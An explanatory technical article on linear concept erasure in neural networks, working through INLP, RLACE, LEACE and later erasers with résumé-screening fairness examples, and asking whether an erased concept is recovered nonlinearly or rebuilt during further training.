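# Linear concept erasure in neural networks, and whether the erased signal moves elsewhere

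## What it means to erase a concept from a representation

Concept erasure is a family of methods for editing a neural network's internal activations so that a chosen property of the input, called a concept, can no longer be predicted from them. The concept might be the gender of a job applicant, the background of a photograph or the part of speech of a word. Linear concept erasure targets only linear classifiers, which make predictions from a weighted sum of the activations. It can completely prevent these classifiers from recovering the concept, but other kinds of classifier may still recover it, and it may become recoverable again if the network keeps training after the edit.

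A language model that screens résumés takes in text and outputs a score. In between, it computes in layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another. The representation of a résumé at a given layer is the full list of activations the network produces for it there, usually hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers. Some of them may well vary with the applicant's gender, even if nobody intended that and the résumé never mentions gender. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes the Amazon case of 2018, in which a résumé-ranking model had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Deleting names from the text is a weak remedy because other details can reveal the same information. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen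 and Marks (2025) added a single line about a college alumni network to anonymised résumés, from which language models inferred race and favoured one group. The signal therefore has to be removed from the activations.

### Probes, directions and projections

To find out whether a representation encodes gender, a researcher collects résumés from applicants of known gender, records the representation of each, and fits a probe: a small classifier or regression that predicts the concept from the representation alone. A linear probe computes

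s(h) = w·h + b

where h is the representation, w holds one weight per activation, w·h is the sum of the activations after multiplying each by its weight, and b is a constant. A nonlinear probe puts something more flexible, often a small neural network, in place of the weighted sum. The word "probe" on its own normally means the linear kind.

A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the screener uses it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make this distinction with the same example in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They write that a screener may represent the applicant's gender but should not base its decision on it.

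The rest is geometry. A representation with d activations is a point in d-dimensional space, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. A direction in that space is a vector v of length 1, and v·h measures how far h lies along it. A subspace is everything reachable by combining several directions; two directions, for instance, span a flat sheet through the origin. Orthogonal projection flattens the space along a chosen direction:

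h′ = h − (v·h)v

This subtracts from h the part that lies along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. For several mutually perpendicular directions, written as the columns of a matrix A, the same operation is h′ = (I − AAᵀ)h, where I is the identity matrix.

It is not obvious which direction to flatten. Suppose a résumé screener has only two activations, and résumé length is unrelated to gender. The first activation equals the length in pages, plus 1 if the applicant is a woman. The second equals the length alone. A two-page résumé then gives (3, 2) for a woman and (2, 2) for a man. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first, which cancels the length and leaves only gender. Its weight vector, (1, −1), is the probe direction. But the average woman's representation differs from the average man's by (1, 0). This is the covariance direction, along which the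 average representation shifts as the concept changes.

Projecting out the covariance direction sends both résumés to (0, 2), which removes the gender difference. Projecting out the probe direction (scaled to length 1) sends the woman's résumé to (2.5, 2.5) and the man's to (2, 2). The best probe can no longer detect gender, but each activation still differs by half a unit between the two résumés, and a new probe can detect that difference.

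### Erasers and linear guardedness

An eraser is a map applied to every representation at a chosen layer so that a given class of probes can no longer detect the concept. Linear erasers have the form r(h) = Ph + b, a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift. Orthogonal projection is one example.

For linear probes, the standard of success is linear guardedness. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines it through the loss, which measures how bad a prediction is. A representation linearly guards a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear probe achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their losses; squared error and the loss behind logistic regression both qualify. A constant guess ignores the résumé, so if 60 per cent of applicants are men, it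 gives every applicant a 60 per cent chance of being a man.

Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same average representation, or, equivalently, when every activation has zero covariance with the concept. Under a convex loss, spreading predictions around their average cannot lower the expected loss. A linear probe therefore does no better on the women's résumés than it would if each had the women's average representation, and the same is true for the men's. If the two averages are equal, the probe makes the same prediction at both, so it can do no better than a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, a probe with a small weight along their difference has a lower logistic loss than the constant guess.

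The guarantee covers only linear probes, and only on the sample used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the eraser equalises the averages of that sample, and the averages of new data may still differ a little. A nonlinear probe may be able to recover the concept even on the original sample. Suppose that one activation holds an applicant's experience relative to the average, and another holds the same number with its sign flipped for men. If men and women have the same average experience, both activations average zero in both groups, so no linear probe can read gender from them. A nonlinear probe can still do so by checking whether the two signs agree.

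### Two scores for a probe

R² suits numeric concepts. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error to the mean squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1. Always guessing the average scores 0, which is chance level, and a poor probe can score below 0 on fresh data. Belrose and colleagues note that guardedness also applies to numeric concepts. When the representation and the concept have zero covariance, least-squares regression cannot beat the constant guess, so its R² on the fitting data is 0.

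The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) suits concepts with two values. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen woman's résumé above a randomly chosen man's, with ties counting as half. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and chance level is 0.5 regardless of the share of women in the pool. A value well below 0.5 also indicates information about gender, since reversing the ranking turns 0.3 into 0.7.

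In the two-activation screener, if half the applicants are women and résumé lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a page, the best probe has an R² of 1 and an AUROC of 1 before erasure. After projection along the probe direction, a refitted probe still reaches an R² of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.76. After projection along the covariance direction, its R² is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5.

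AUROC and linear guardedness do not always agree, because AUROC compares rankings and guardedness compares averages. Suppose a linear score gives four men 1 point each, three women 0 and a fourth woman 4. Both groups average 1, but the AUROC is 0.25. He et al. make the general point, and add that a logistic probe fitted to its optimum on guarded data outputs a constant, so its AUROC on that data is exactly 0.5. After erasure, an AUROC away from 0.5 is therefore weaker evidence of a failed eraser when it comes from an old probe than from a refitted one.

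### Why people erase concepts

One reason to erase a concept is fairness, since a scoring tool that learns from biased hiring scores can pick up the bias through its representations. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes recruitment tools whose scores became correlated with the gender information in their text representations. Karvonen and Marks, who edited such information directly, gave language models realistic hiring prompts with company names, culture descriptions and instructions to accept only the top 10 per cent. Interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of Black over White and female over male candidates, although every prompt warned against bias.

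The two authors then computed race and gender directions as differences between average activations on a separate synthetic dataset. While the model ran, they fixed each representation's position along those directions at the midpoint between the two groups. Setting the position to zero, as plain projection does, left some models unable to give a valid answer. The gaps fell below 2.5 per cent in every case and below 1 per cent in most. This kind of edit doesn't require knowing in advance which group the model favours, which is useful because *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models, found that the direction of the racial gap reversed across model generations.

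Researchers also erase concepts to test what a model uses. If erasing a concept damages the model's performance, and erasing a random subspace of the same size does not, the model was probably relying on the concept. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. Its prediction error on text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older, cruder eraser raised the error to 3.24. Belrose and colleagues think it destroyed other useful features along with the concept, so anyone using it alone would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

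Both uses leave the network's weights unchanged, but some researchers erase concepts during training instead. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes removing unwanted concept directions while fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, so that the model learns to solve the task without them. Because the representation changes during training, it is much harder to tell when a concept has been erased.

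### Two meanings of "converge"

People ask whether concept erasure converges and can mean quite different things by it.

In one sense, the network is already trained and its representations are fixed, so convergence means only that the procedure that fits the eraser has stopped. Of the best-known linear erasers, LEACE is computed from a formula in one step, whereas INLP and RLACE are fitted iteratively. The stopping point depends partly on the procedure. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) shows that changing only the coordinates of the data can increase the number of rounds from one to two for the same one-directional concept.

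In the other sense, the network is still training. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the task loss, and every step can alter the representation the eraser acts on. A fixed eraser doesn't change after it is first fitted, while a refitted eraser is recomputed at intervals on the current representation. The network and eraser have converged jointly when training with the eraser in place no longer changes the weights and fitting the eraser again returns the same eraser. Neither condition implies the other. The weights can stop changing under a fixed eraser that no longer fits the representation. Each refit can also finish perfectly, in the first sense, while the weights keep changing between refits and the pair never converges.

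### Four things that pass for relocation

Suppose an engineer erases gender from the screener and a probe later detects it again. Saying that the signal moved could describe at least four different events.

1. The eraser never removed the whole concept. A new probe reads gender from the erased representation straight away, before any further training. This happens in the two-activation screener after projection along the probe direction. It also covers nonlinear traces that were present all along and that a linear eraser does not touch.
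2. A later layer recomputes the concept. Linear probes fail at the erased layer and work again further up, because the layers above combine whatever the eraser left. This requires no change in the weights. In the image network DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found linear probes for the background close to chance at the erased layer and working again within two layers, though they were also training that network, so the case does not isolate the effect.
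3. Training rebuilds the concept in a new direction. The old probe fails, but a refitted linear probe reads gender from what the eraser lets through. The name for this is re-encoding.
4. Training stores the concept in a nonlinear code. Refitted linear probes fail at the erased layer, a nonlinear probe succeeds, and the code has grown, or the layers above have learned to read it, since the erasure. The flipped-sign activations above are a code of this kind.

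The distinction matters in practice because a better-fitted linear eraser fixes incomplete linear removal but doesn't remove a concept that is encoded nonlinearly. Several of these events can happen in one network at once.

Belrose and colleagues left open whether a network trained under an erasure constraint would get around it by learning completely nonlinear representations of the concept. The broader question is whether the signal comes back, and in what form, when a linear eraser removes a concept from a network that continues training. If someone keeps refitting the eraser, do the network and eraser ever reach a stable state? And does the network keep the core features, meaning the skills and experience on which the screener should base its score?

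## How linear erasers are fitted and when they stop

Researchers fit INLP, RLACE and LEACE to representations from a frozen network, with each representation labelled for the concept. The three methods can produce quite different results on the same data, and an example with only two activations shows why.

Let the concept z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let n be standard normal noise, independent of z. The representation is

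x = (z + n, n)

This is the two-activation résumé screener in simpler units. Here z is gender, and n is the résumé's length, measured in half-pages from the average. The probe direction is still (1, −1), and the covariance direction is still (1, 0).

### INLP: delete what the probe found, then try again

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. The null space of a probe is the set of points where its weighted sum w·x is zero, so a probe can't distinguish between representations that someone has projected onto its null space. The procedure is:

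1. Fit a linear probe that predicts the concept.
2. Project every representation onto that probe's null space, which flattens the data along its weight vector.
3. Fit a new probe to the flattened data and project again.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than guessing the most common class.

The published algorithm takes the number of rounds as an input, so in practice a user can also just pick a number.

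Later rounds don't undo earlier ones because each probe trains on data that no longer varies along the earlier directions. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the successive weight vectors are perpendicular and that the combined map is a single orthogonal projection. For a two-valued concept, each round removes one dimension.

The paper's main test used GloVe, a collection of word vectors (one list of numbers per word). The test took the 7,500 words that leaned most towards "he", the 7,500 that leaned most towards "she" and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier separated the male-leaning from the female-leaning words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy fell to 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network could still recover much of the distinction. The paper concludes that "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace, a claim that has not held up well.

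The same paper inserts the projection just before the last layer of a trained classifier, freezes everything below it, and refits only the last layer, so that layer is retrained on representations from which gender is not linearly readable. The guarantee covers a dataset of many professions as a whole, but gender can still be readable within one profession, such as nursing. To address this, the paper fits each round's probe on people from one randomly chosen profession.

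On the two-activation example, INLP's first round projects out (1, −1). What remains lies along (1, 1) and has the value

(z + 2n)/√2

The first round deleted the combination in which the noise cancelled. The remaining combination still contains z, with noise twice as large. Guessing z from its sign is correct 69 per cent of the time, so INLP continues. The second round deletes the only remaining direction and sends every representation to (0, 0), which removes both the concept and n, even though n was unrelated to the concept.

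### Why the probe direction is usually the wrong one to delete

The least-squares probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹c, where c is the covariance between the representation and the concept, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the representation. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ tilts the probe away from c so that correlated noise in different activations cancels. This is ideal for predicting the concept, but the class averages differ along c, so deleting the probe's direction instead removes only part of the difference.

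One round is enough when Σ⁻¹c points in the same direction as c. This requires the data's position along c to be uncorrelated with its position along every perpendicular direction, which is rarely true of activations in a trained network.

Stronger shared noise makes the mismatch worse. With x = (z + 3n, n), the best probe is (1, −3), which puts most of its weight on the activation that contains no information about the concept. Deleting that direction preserves 95 per cent of the difference between the class averages, although a new probe guesses z correctly only 62 per cent of the time because the remaining noise is large relative to that difference.

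*A mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, a LessWrong post, reports the same thing in the language model GPT-2. Its author trained a linear classifier to tell sentences about men from sentences about women, using activations from about halfway through the network, and projected out the classifier's direction. A new classifier still reached 90 per cent accuracy, down from 95, and the model's output hardly changed. Affecting the model's use of gender required removing more than five dimensions. RLACE found a single direction whose removal cut accuracy to about 50 per cent and made the model sometimes write "she" where "he" was more appropriate.

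The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.6, where 1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. In the example above, the cosine similarity between (1, −1) and (1, 0) is 0.71. The author reports the same pattern for left-wing versus right-wing politics. The experiments are informal, but their results agree with the algebra.

Shauli Ravfogel, first author of the INLP and RLACE papers, commented on the post that the result had surprised his group too. RLACE had started as an attempt to prove INLP optimal, which turned out to be false for classification. According to Ravfogel, deleting the subspace that encodes a concept most saliently leaves a subspace that doesn't encode it when the aim is to minimize explained variance or correlation, but this fails empirically for the logistic loss.

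He also pointed out that INLP has to remove many dimensions even on its own training data. Overfitting doesn't explain this, because it would show up as a difference between training data and new data.

### RLACE: a game between probe and eraser

RLACE, short for relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, judges a deletion by what the best remaining probe can do. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, formulate this as a game between a probe with weights θ and an eraser P:

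min over θ, max over P of Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, θ·Pxᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the concept label of example i, ℓ is the loss, and Σ is a sum over examples. One side of the game adjusts θ to lower the total loss, and the other adjusts P to raise it. P must be an orthogonal projection that removes k dimensions. The user sets k beforehand, ideally to the smallest value at which the loss reaches its maximum.

INLP optimizes only the probe in this game. In each round, it finds the θ with the lowest loss and deletes it, without checking whether a different deletion would have raised the loss more. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes INLP and RLACE as different ways to reach the same kind of guardedness, with INLP deleting dimensions sequentially and RLACE deleting a fixed number of them. The paper's framework can edit several concepts and task features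 together, and it reduces to RLACE's criterion when the user restricts it to one concept and RLACE's family of projections.

For squared error, the RLACE game has an exact solution. With centred data, the best eraser deletes the covariance direction Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the representations and y is the list of concept values. The probe's error then equals the variance of the concept, which is the error of a constant guess. INLP's first direction is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, and the additional inverse changes (1, 0) to (1, −1) in the example. Ravfogel and colleagues use this comparison to show that INLP may delete more dimensions than necessary.

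INLP is optimal in some versions of the game between the probe and the eraser. For example, in partial least squares, the probe is the unit-length direction with the greatest covariance with the concept. This is the covariance direction itself, so deleting it is optimal.

RLACE has no formula for logistic regression, so it uses gradient steps. This creates another problem, because orthogonal projections do not form a convex set, so a weighted average of two projections may not be a projection. For example, averaging the projection that deletes the first activation with the one that deletes the second gives a map that halves both. RLACE therefore lets P range over all such averages, a set called the Fantope. It consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of dimensions kept. An eigenvalue of 0 deletes a direction, 1 keeps it, and anything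 in between shrinks it.

Training then alternates between a gradient step on θ to reduce the loss and a gradient step on P to increase it. If the step on P takes it outside the Fantope, the algorithm moves P to the nearest point in the Fantope. At the end, the algorithm must still convert a blended P into a true projection.

In the relaxed game, the loss is convex in both the probe's parameters and P. The paper describes the game as convex–concave, a kind that gradient methods usually handle well, but that would require the loss to be concave in P. Because the eraser is maximizing a convex function, it can end at a local maximum, so the alternating steps are not guaranteed to settle on the best eraser. A flat loss curve is therefore a poor reason to stop, and it is safer to fit a new probe from scratch to the erased data.

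In the two-activation example with k = 1, the best RLACE eraser deletes the direction (1, 0). This single projection removes z and leaves (0, n).

### Why zero covariance is the same as linear guardedness

RLACE's closed form for squared error deletes the covariance direction. Belrose and colleagues proved that deleting this direction is also enough to erase the concept for linear predictors under every convex loss, including logistic loss. The previous section outlines their argument, and the full proof is short for two classes.

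Let Z be 1 for women and 0 for men, let p be the share of women, and let X be the representation. By the definition of covariance,

Cov(X, Z) = E[XZ] − E[X]E[Z] = p(E[X | Z = 1] − E[X])

where E[·] is an average and E[X | Z = 1] is the average over women only. Since p is not zero, the covariance vanishes exactly when the women's average equals the overall average. The men's average must then equal it too.

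Suppose the averages are equal, and take any linear probe w·X + b and any convex loss L. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Applied within each class, it gives

E[L(w·X + b, Z)] ≥ E[L(w·E[X | Z] + b, Z)] = E[L(w·E[X] + b, Z)]

The expression on the right is the loss of a probe that outputs the same number for every input. Linear guardedness therefore holds, meaning that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess.

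The converse needs only one convex loss, so take the logistic. The best constant guess gives everyone probability p. Now let the probe's weights move slightly away from zero. At that point, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is

E[(p − Z)X] = −Cov(X, Z)

If the constant guess really is the best that a linear probe can do, this gradient must be zero, and so must the covariance.

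By the last formula, a logistic probe that starts from the constant guess and is trained by gradient descent takes its first step along the covariance direction. It turns towards the probe direction only later, as it learns to cancel noise.

Belrose and colleagues prove the result for any number of classes. They also add an equivalent condition, statistical parity, which means that every linear predictor has the same average output in every class.

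This notion of guardedness differs slightly from INLP's original one, which uses accuracy. The earlier linear score, which gave four men 1 point each, three women 0 and a fourth woman 4, is linearly guarded. Yet classifying everyone below half a point as a woman and everyone else as a man is correct for seven of the eight people. An INLP user who searched over thresholds would therefore keep erasing, while a LEACE user would stop.

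The theorem tells us which linear erasers work. If r(x) = Px + b, then

Cov(r(X), Z) = P Cov(X, Z)

The eraser succeeds exactly when P sends the covariance to zero. A two-valued concept therefore requires deleting only one direction, however many activations there are. With k classes, the covariance has k columns, but they sum to zero because the class labels always add up to 1, so deleting k − 1 directions is enough. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) also notes that the number of dimensions closed-form linear erasers delete depends only on the number of classes.

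This raises doubts about whether INLP needed its 35 rounds on GloVe. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already compared those rounds with Mean Projection, a single projection along the difference between the class averages. Mean Projection hid gender about as well and disturbed the rest of the space less. Randomly chosen words kept more of their nearest neighbours, and similarity scores stayed closer to the originals.

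INLP did better on WEAT, a test of stereotyped associations between sets of words. But most of its effects came after gender was already linearly guarded, and the paper gives this as a reason to doubt that the additional rounds were removing subtler forms of bias. The GPT-2 post credits this paper with explaining the mystery.

### LEACE: the smallest edit that works

Many maps send the covariance to zero, including the useless one that turns every representation into the same point. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, picks the map with the smallest mean squared change to the representation. Belrose and colleagues derive it in closed form:

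r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − E[X])

W is a whitening matrix, Σ to the power −½, which rescales and mixes the activations until they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened covariance directions, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. (If some activations are redundant, a generalised inverse replaces the ordinary one.)

In the example, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the computation goes like this:

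1. Whitening turns x into ((2z + n)/√5, (2n − z)/√5). These two activations are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.
2. The whitened covariance direction is (2, −1)/√5, and the data's position along it is exactly z. Removing it leaves n(1, 2)/√5.
3. Undoing the whitening gives (n, n).

Whitening makes the two directions the same. Once the feature covariance Σ is the identity matrix, Σ⁻¹c equals c, so the best least-squares probe points along the covariance direction c. INLP would then need only one round.

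For a two-valued concept, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − c (w·(x − E[X]))/(w·c)

where c is the covariance direction and w is the least-squares probe direction. LEACE uses both. It estimates the concept with w, which has the least noise, and subtracts the estimate along c, where the class averages differ. In the example, w reads z perfectly, and the subtraction takes z out of the first activation and leaves n behind.

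It is easy to check that no linear eraser can do this with a smaller edit. Any matrix that sends (1, 0) to zero must map x to nv for some fixed vector v = (v₁, v₂). Its mean squared change is

1 + (1 − v₁)² + (1 − v₂)²

The 1 is unavoidable when removing z, and the other terms vanish only at v = (1, 1), which is LEACE. Orthogonally projecting out (1, 0) corresponds to v = (0, 1), which adds another 1 because it also removes the noise in the first activation.

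| Eraser | Resulting representation | Mean squared change | Accuracy of the best linear guess of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | ((z + 2n)/2, (z + 2n)/2) | 0.5 | 69% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | 50% |
| Projection along (1, 0) | (0, n) | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 1 | 50% |

Earlier work mostly assumed that an eraser should be an orthogonal projection, because that moves each point to the nearest point in the target subspace. LEACE is generally an oblique projection, which moves points toward the subspace at an angle that isn't perpendicular to it. In the example, it moves each point horizontally onto the diagonal line where the activations are equal. That line is a better target than the vertical axis because the noise already lies along it.

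Belrose and colleagues also prove that the same map is best whether one measures the size of the edit by ordinary distance or by any other distance that comes from an inner product. This includes distances that count some activations more heavily than others.

LEACE needs one pass over the data to estimate the averages and covariances, and fitting it again to the same sample gives the same map. This makes it convenient to refit while a network trains.

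### The number of rounds is not the number of directions

Jin, Dong and colleagues show in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that if INLP takes 30 rounds to erase a concept, this does not imply that the network spreads the concept over 30 directions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues came close to equating rounds with directions in their "dozens to hundreds", and more recent work on video models did so explicitly.

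The argument starts from a change of coordinates. Let S and N be independent standard normal variables, let the concept be the sign of S, and let the representation be (S + aN, N) for a fixed number a. Changing a only changes how much of the second activation is mixed into the first. Subtracting a times the second activation from the first undoes the mixing, and a network could absorb that subtraction into its next layer and compute exactly the same outputs. For every a, one direction is enough to predict the concept, and deleting one direction is enough to erase it.

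Yet the iterative procedure, fitted by least squares to unlimited data, stops after one round when a = 0 and after two otherwise. At a = 1 the representation has the same form as (z + n, n). The second round is needed because, as described above, mixing makes the probe direction differ from the covariance direction. Adding a penalty on large weights doesn't help.

An increase from one round to two can make a tiny effect look large. After the first round, the best remaining probe has an R² of 0.13 at a = 1 but only about 0.006 at a = 0.1, which is too low to trigger a second round under most practical stopping rules. The number of rounds therefore also depends on the stopping threshold.

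The discrepancy grows in larger spaces. Jin and colleagues built representations with eight activations in which two directions contained the whole concept. With the original coordinates, or any rotation of them, the procedure removed two directions. They then tried 50 random mixings of the coordinates at each of four strengths. Even at the mildest strength, which stretched some directions three times as much as others, the procedure removed all eight directions every time.

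They also tested the stopping rule from the video research, using probes trained by gradient descent on 4,000 samples. The concept was an angle, and each probe predicted its sine and cosine. Without mixing, all 20 runs stopped after one successful round. At a = 1, the runs averaged 5.75 rounds and ranged from three to the cap of eight, although the representation had only four dimensions and each round was supposed to remove two. In that implementation, the product of the successive projections is not necessarily a clean projection, so doubling the number of rounds overestimates how many dimensions were removed. With only 1,000 samples, five of the 20 runs never reached a second successful round.

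The count stays the same when the coordinates change if the notion of perpendicular changes with them, because every step of the procedure then matches its counterpart in the other coordinate system. Measuring angles with the data's own covariance matrix has this property, and it returned the correct count of two in every eight-activation trial. Jin and colleagues do not call covariance the true geometry of concepts, since other suitably transformed measures are just as consistent. Common fixes for noisy covariance estimates, such as shrinking them towards the identity matrix, generally break the invariance.

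The criticism concerns only the interpretation of the count. It doesn't affect whether an INLP eraser guards a concept, or other evidence about how a model encodes the concept, such as steering experiments. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) applies a similar test to the number of components that a permutation test selects in language-model activations. It requires such a count to be stable under exact relabelling before treating it as a property of the model.

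### Erasing a concept without disturbing the task

The smallest edit to a representation isn't necessarily the least harmful to the task. Suppose n now stands for an applicant's experience, and past hiring scores follow y = n + z/2, so they reward experience but also favour women. The covariance of x = (z + n, n) with the score is (1.5, 1). After LEACE it is (1, 1), because erasing gender also removes the part of the first activation's covariance with the score that came from gender.

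SPLICE, a linear eraser from 2025, adds a constraint to prevent this. Write t for the covariance between the representation and the task label. SPLICE requires

Pc = 0 and Pt = t

so the concept's covariance vanishes and the task's stays exactly as it was. Among all the maps that satisfy both conditions, it takes the one with the smallest mean squared change. Two activations leave no choice, and the result is (1.5n, n), with a mean squared change of 1.25 against LEACE's 1. The conditions contradict each other if c and t point the same way, as they would if the scores in the data depended on nothing but gender.

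Whether the constraint helps depends on whether the downstream layer is retrained. Plain projection gives (0, n), LEACE gives (n, n) and SPLICE gives (1.5n, n), so all three contain only n. A new linear layer trained without a penalty on large weights would make the same predictions from any of them. However, the choice of eraser can affect a layer that is left unchanged. Suppose that layer takes only the first activation as input. Before erasure, its input has a covariance of 1.5 with the score. After erasure, the covariance is 0 under plain projection, 1 under LEACE and 1.5 under SPLICE.

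In the hiring example, 0.5 of the preserved 1.5 originally came from gender, and SPLICE replaces that part by amplifying experience. The layer above can no longer recover gender linearly, but its input is as strongly associated as before with the scores, which were already biased.

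## What linear erasure leaves in an unchanged representation

A successful linear eraser gives every class the same average representation. The classes may still differ in other ways, such as how widely their representations spread or which activations rise and fall together, and a nonlinear probe can use any of these differences. If the weights stay fixed, any signal the probe finds after erasure was already there and did not move from elsewhere. Further training can strengthen such a signal.

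### Two classes with the same average

Let c be standard normal, let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of c, and let the representation be

x = (c, zc)

These are the flipped-sign activations from the first section, with c as experience and z as gender. The representations with z = +1 lie on the rising diagonal and those with z = −1 on the falling one, forming an X. Both classes average (0, 0). Every linear probe is at chance, with an R² of at most 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. LEACE returns the representation unchanged because the class averages are already equal.

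Yet the product of the two activations is

c · zc = zc²

which has the sign of z every time. A nonlinear probe that multiplies the activations is always right.

A linear score with a well-chosen threshold can still do better than guessing, as with the eight applicants in the previous section. Here, predicting +1 whenever the sum of the two activations is positive is right 75 per cent of the time.

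The two activations have a covariance of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and these cancel in the pooled data. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) uses a projection called CovMatch, which deletes the two directions in which the classes' variances differ most. In the example, these are the two diagonals, which span the whole space, so CovMatch sends every representation to (0, 0). Deleting only the second activation would leave (c, 0), which keeps all of c and contains no information about z.

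### What a small neural network reads after LEACE

Avitan and colleagues also measured how much LEACE leaves behind in practice. They applied LEACE to representations from halfway through 13 language models, then trained a new nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 128 hidden units. The erased concepts were the gender of the person in a short biography, the safety of a response, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The table gives the probe's average accuracy.

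| Concept | Always guessing the larger class | After LEACE | After LEACE and CovMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |

CovMatch removed almost all of the sycophancy signal that LEACE had left, but much less of the remaining gender signal. These are averages, and results differed widely between models. After LEACE, the probe predicted gender with 88.9 per cent accuracy from Llama-3.2-3B and 53.9 per cent from Gemma-3-12B, where always guessing the larger class would have been just as accurate.

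The Gemma result is suspicious because accuracy rose to 60.6 per cent after CovMatch deleted two more directions. CovMatch works only on LEACE's output, so it can't have added information about gender. The first probe must have missed some of that information, perhaps because it predicted the same gender for everyone. A single small network scoring at chance is therefore weak evidence that a concept is gone.

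### Linear erasure in a larger space

Another approach is to add nonlinear functions of the activations to the representation and then erase linearly. In the example above, if the product of the two activations is added as a third activation, a linear probe can read z from it, and a linear eraser can delete it.

Listing every product of several hundred activations takes a lot of computation. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that avoids this by computing the inner product of two expanded lists directly from the original representations. For example, (x·x′)² corresponds to a list of all squares and pairwise products.

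Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, applied this idea to gender. When the eraser and the probe used the same kernel, the eraser hid gender reasonably well and did little damage to the representation. But other nonlinear probes could still recover gender.

They explain that each kernel has its own set of features, which changes even when only the kernel's settings change. Removing a concept from one set doesn't necessarily remove it from another. The set for (x·x′)² doesn't include the original activations, so erasing a concept there may not stop an ordinary linear probe from finding it.

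Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that the eraser is vulnerable even within its own feature space. The running example shows why. With the product added, the representation is

(c, zc, zc²)

Only the product of c and zc covaries with z, so LEACE deletes it and leaves (c, zc, 0). No linear probe can recover z from what remains, but a nonlinear probe can multiply c by zc to recover the deleted product. According to Akbari and colleagues, linear erasure in a kernel's feature space would guarantee independence only if the expanded features were approximately Gaussian.

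### Removing dependence itself

Akbari and colleagues propose Obliviator, an eraser designed to make the representation statistically independent of the concept. Two quantities are independent if no function of one covaries with any function of the other. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence by summing the squared covariances between matched pairs of smooth functions, one of the representation and one of the concept. With suitable kernels, it is zero exactly when the two are independent.

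For a sample of n examples, the estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

where K contains the kernel values for every pair of representations, L contains those for every pair of concept labels, and H subtracts the averages. In the running example, the product of the activations has a covariance of 1 with z, so a kernel that includes products gives an HSIC above zero even though every linear covariance is zero.

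Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. It trains a small neural network to transform the current representation. The loss rewards a low HSIC with the unwanted concept. It also rewards a high HSIC with the original representation, with the current one and, if labels are available, with the task.
2. It considers smooth functions of the network's output that have zero covariance with the concept. From these it picks the ones that covary most with the information it should keep, and their values become the next representation.

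After each round of erasure, Akbari and colleagues train ten new probes on the result, and they stop when the most accurate one does about as well as always guessing the larger class. The choice of probes therefore determines when erasure ends. Three of the probes come from training the same neural network, with two hidden layers, three times. The other seven are support vector machines with different settings, which use a kernel to draw a curved boundary between classes.

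On representations of short biographies from the language model BERT, accuracy at predicting gender fell from 99.4 per cent to about 54 per cent, the share of men in the data. Across three datasets, the best competing eraser left accuracy 8 to 14 points above chance. A deeper neural network and several random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) did no better than the original ten probes. The deeper network's accuracy on its training data also fell to nearly chance. This is stronger evidence than failure on new data, because a flexible classifier can often memorise its training examples even when they contain no general pattern.

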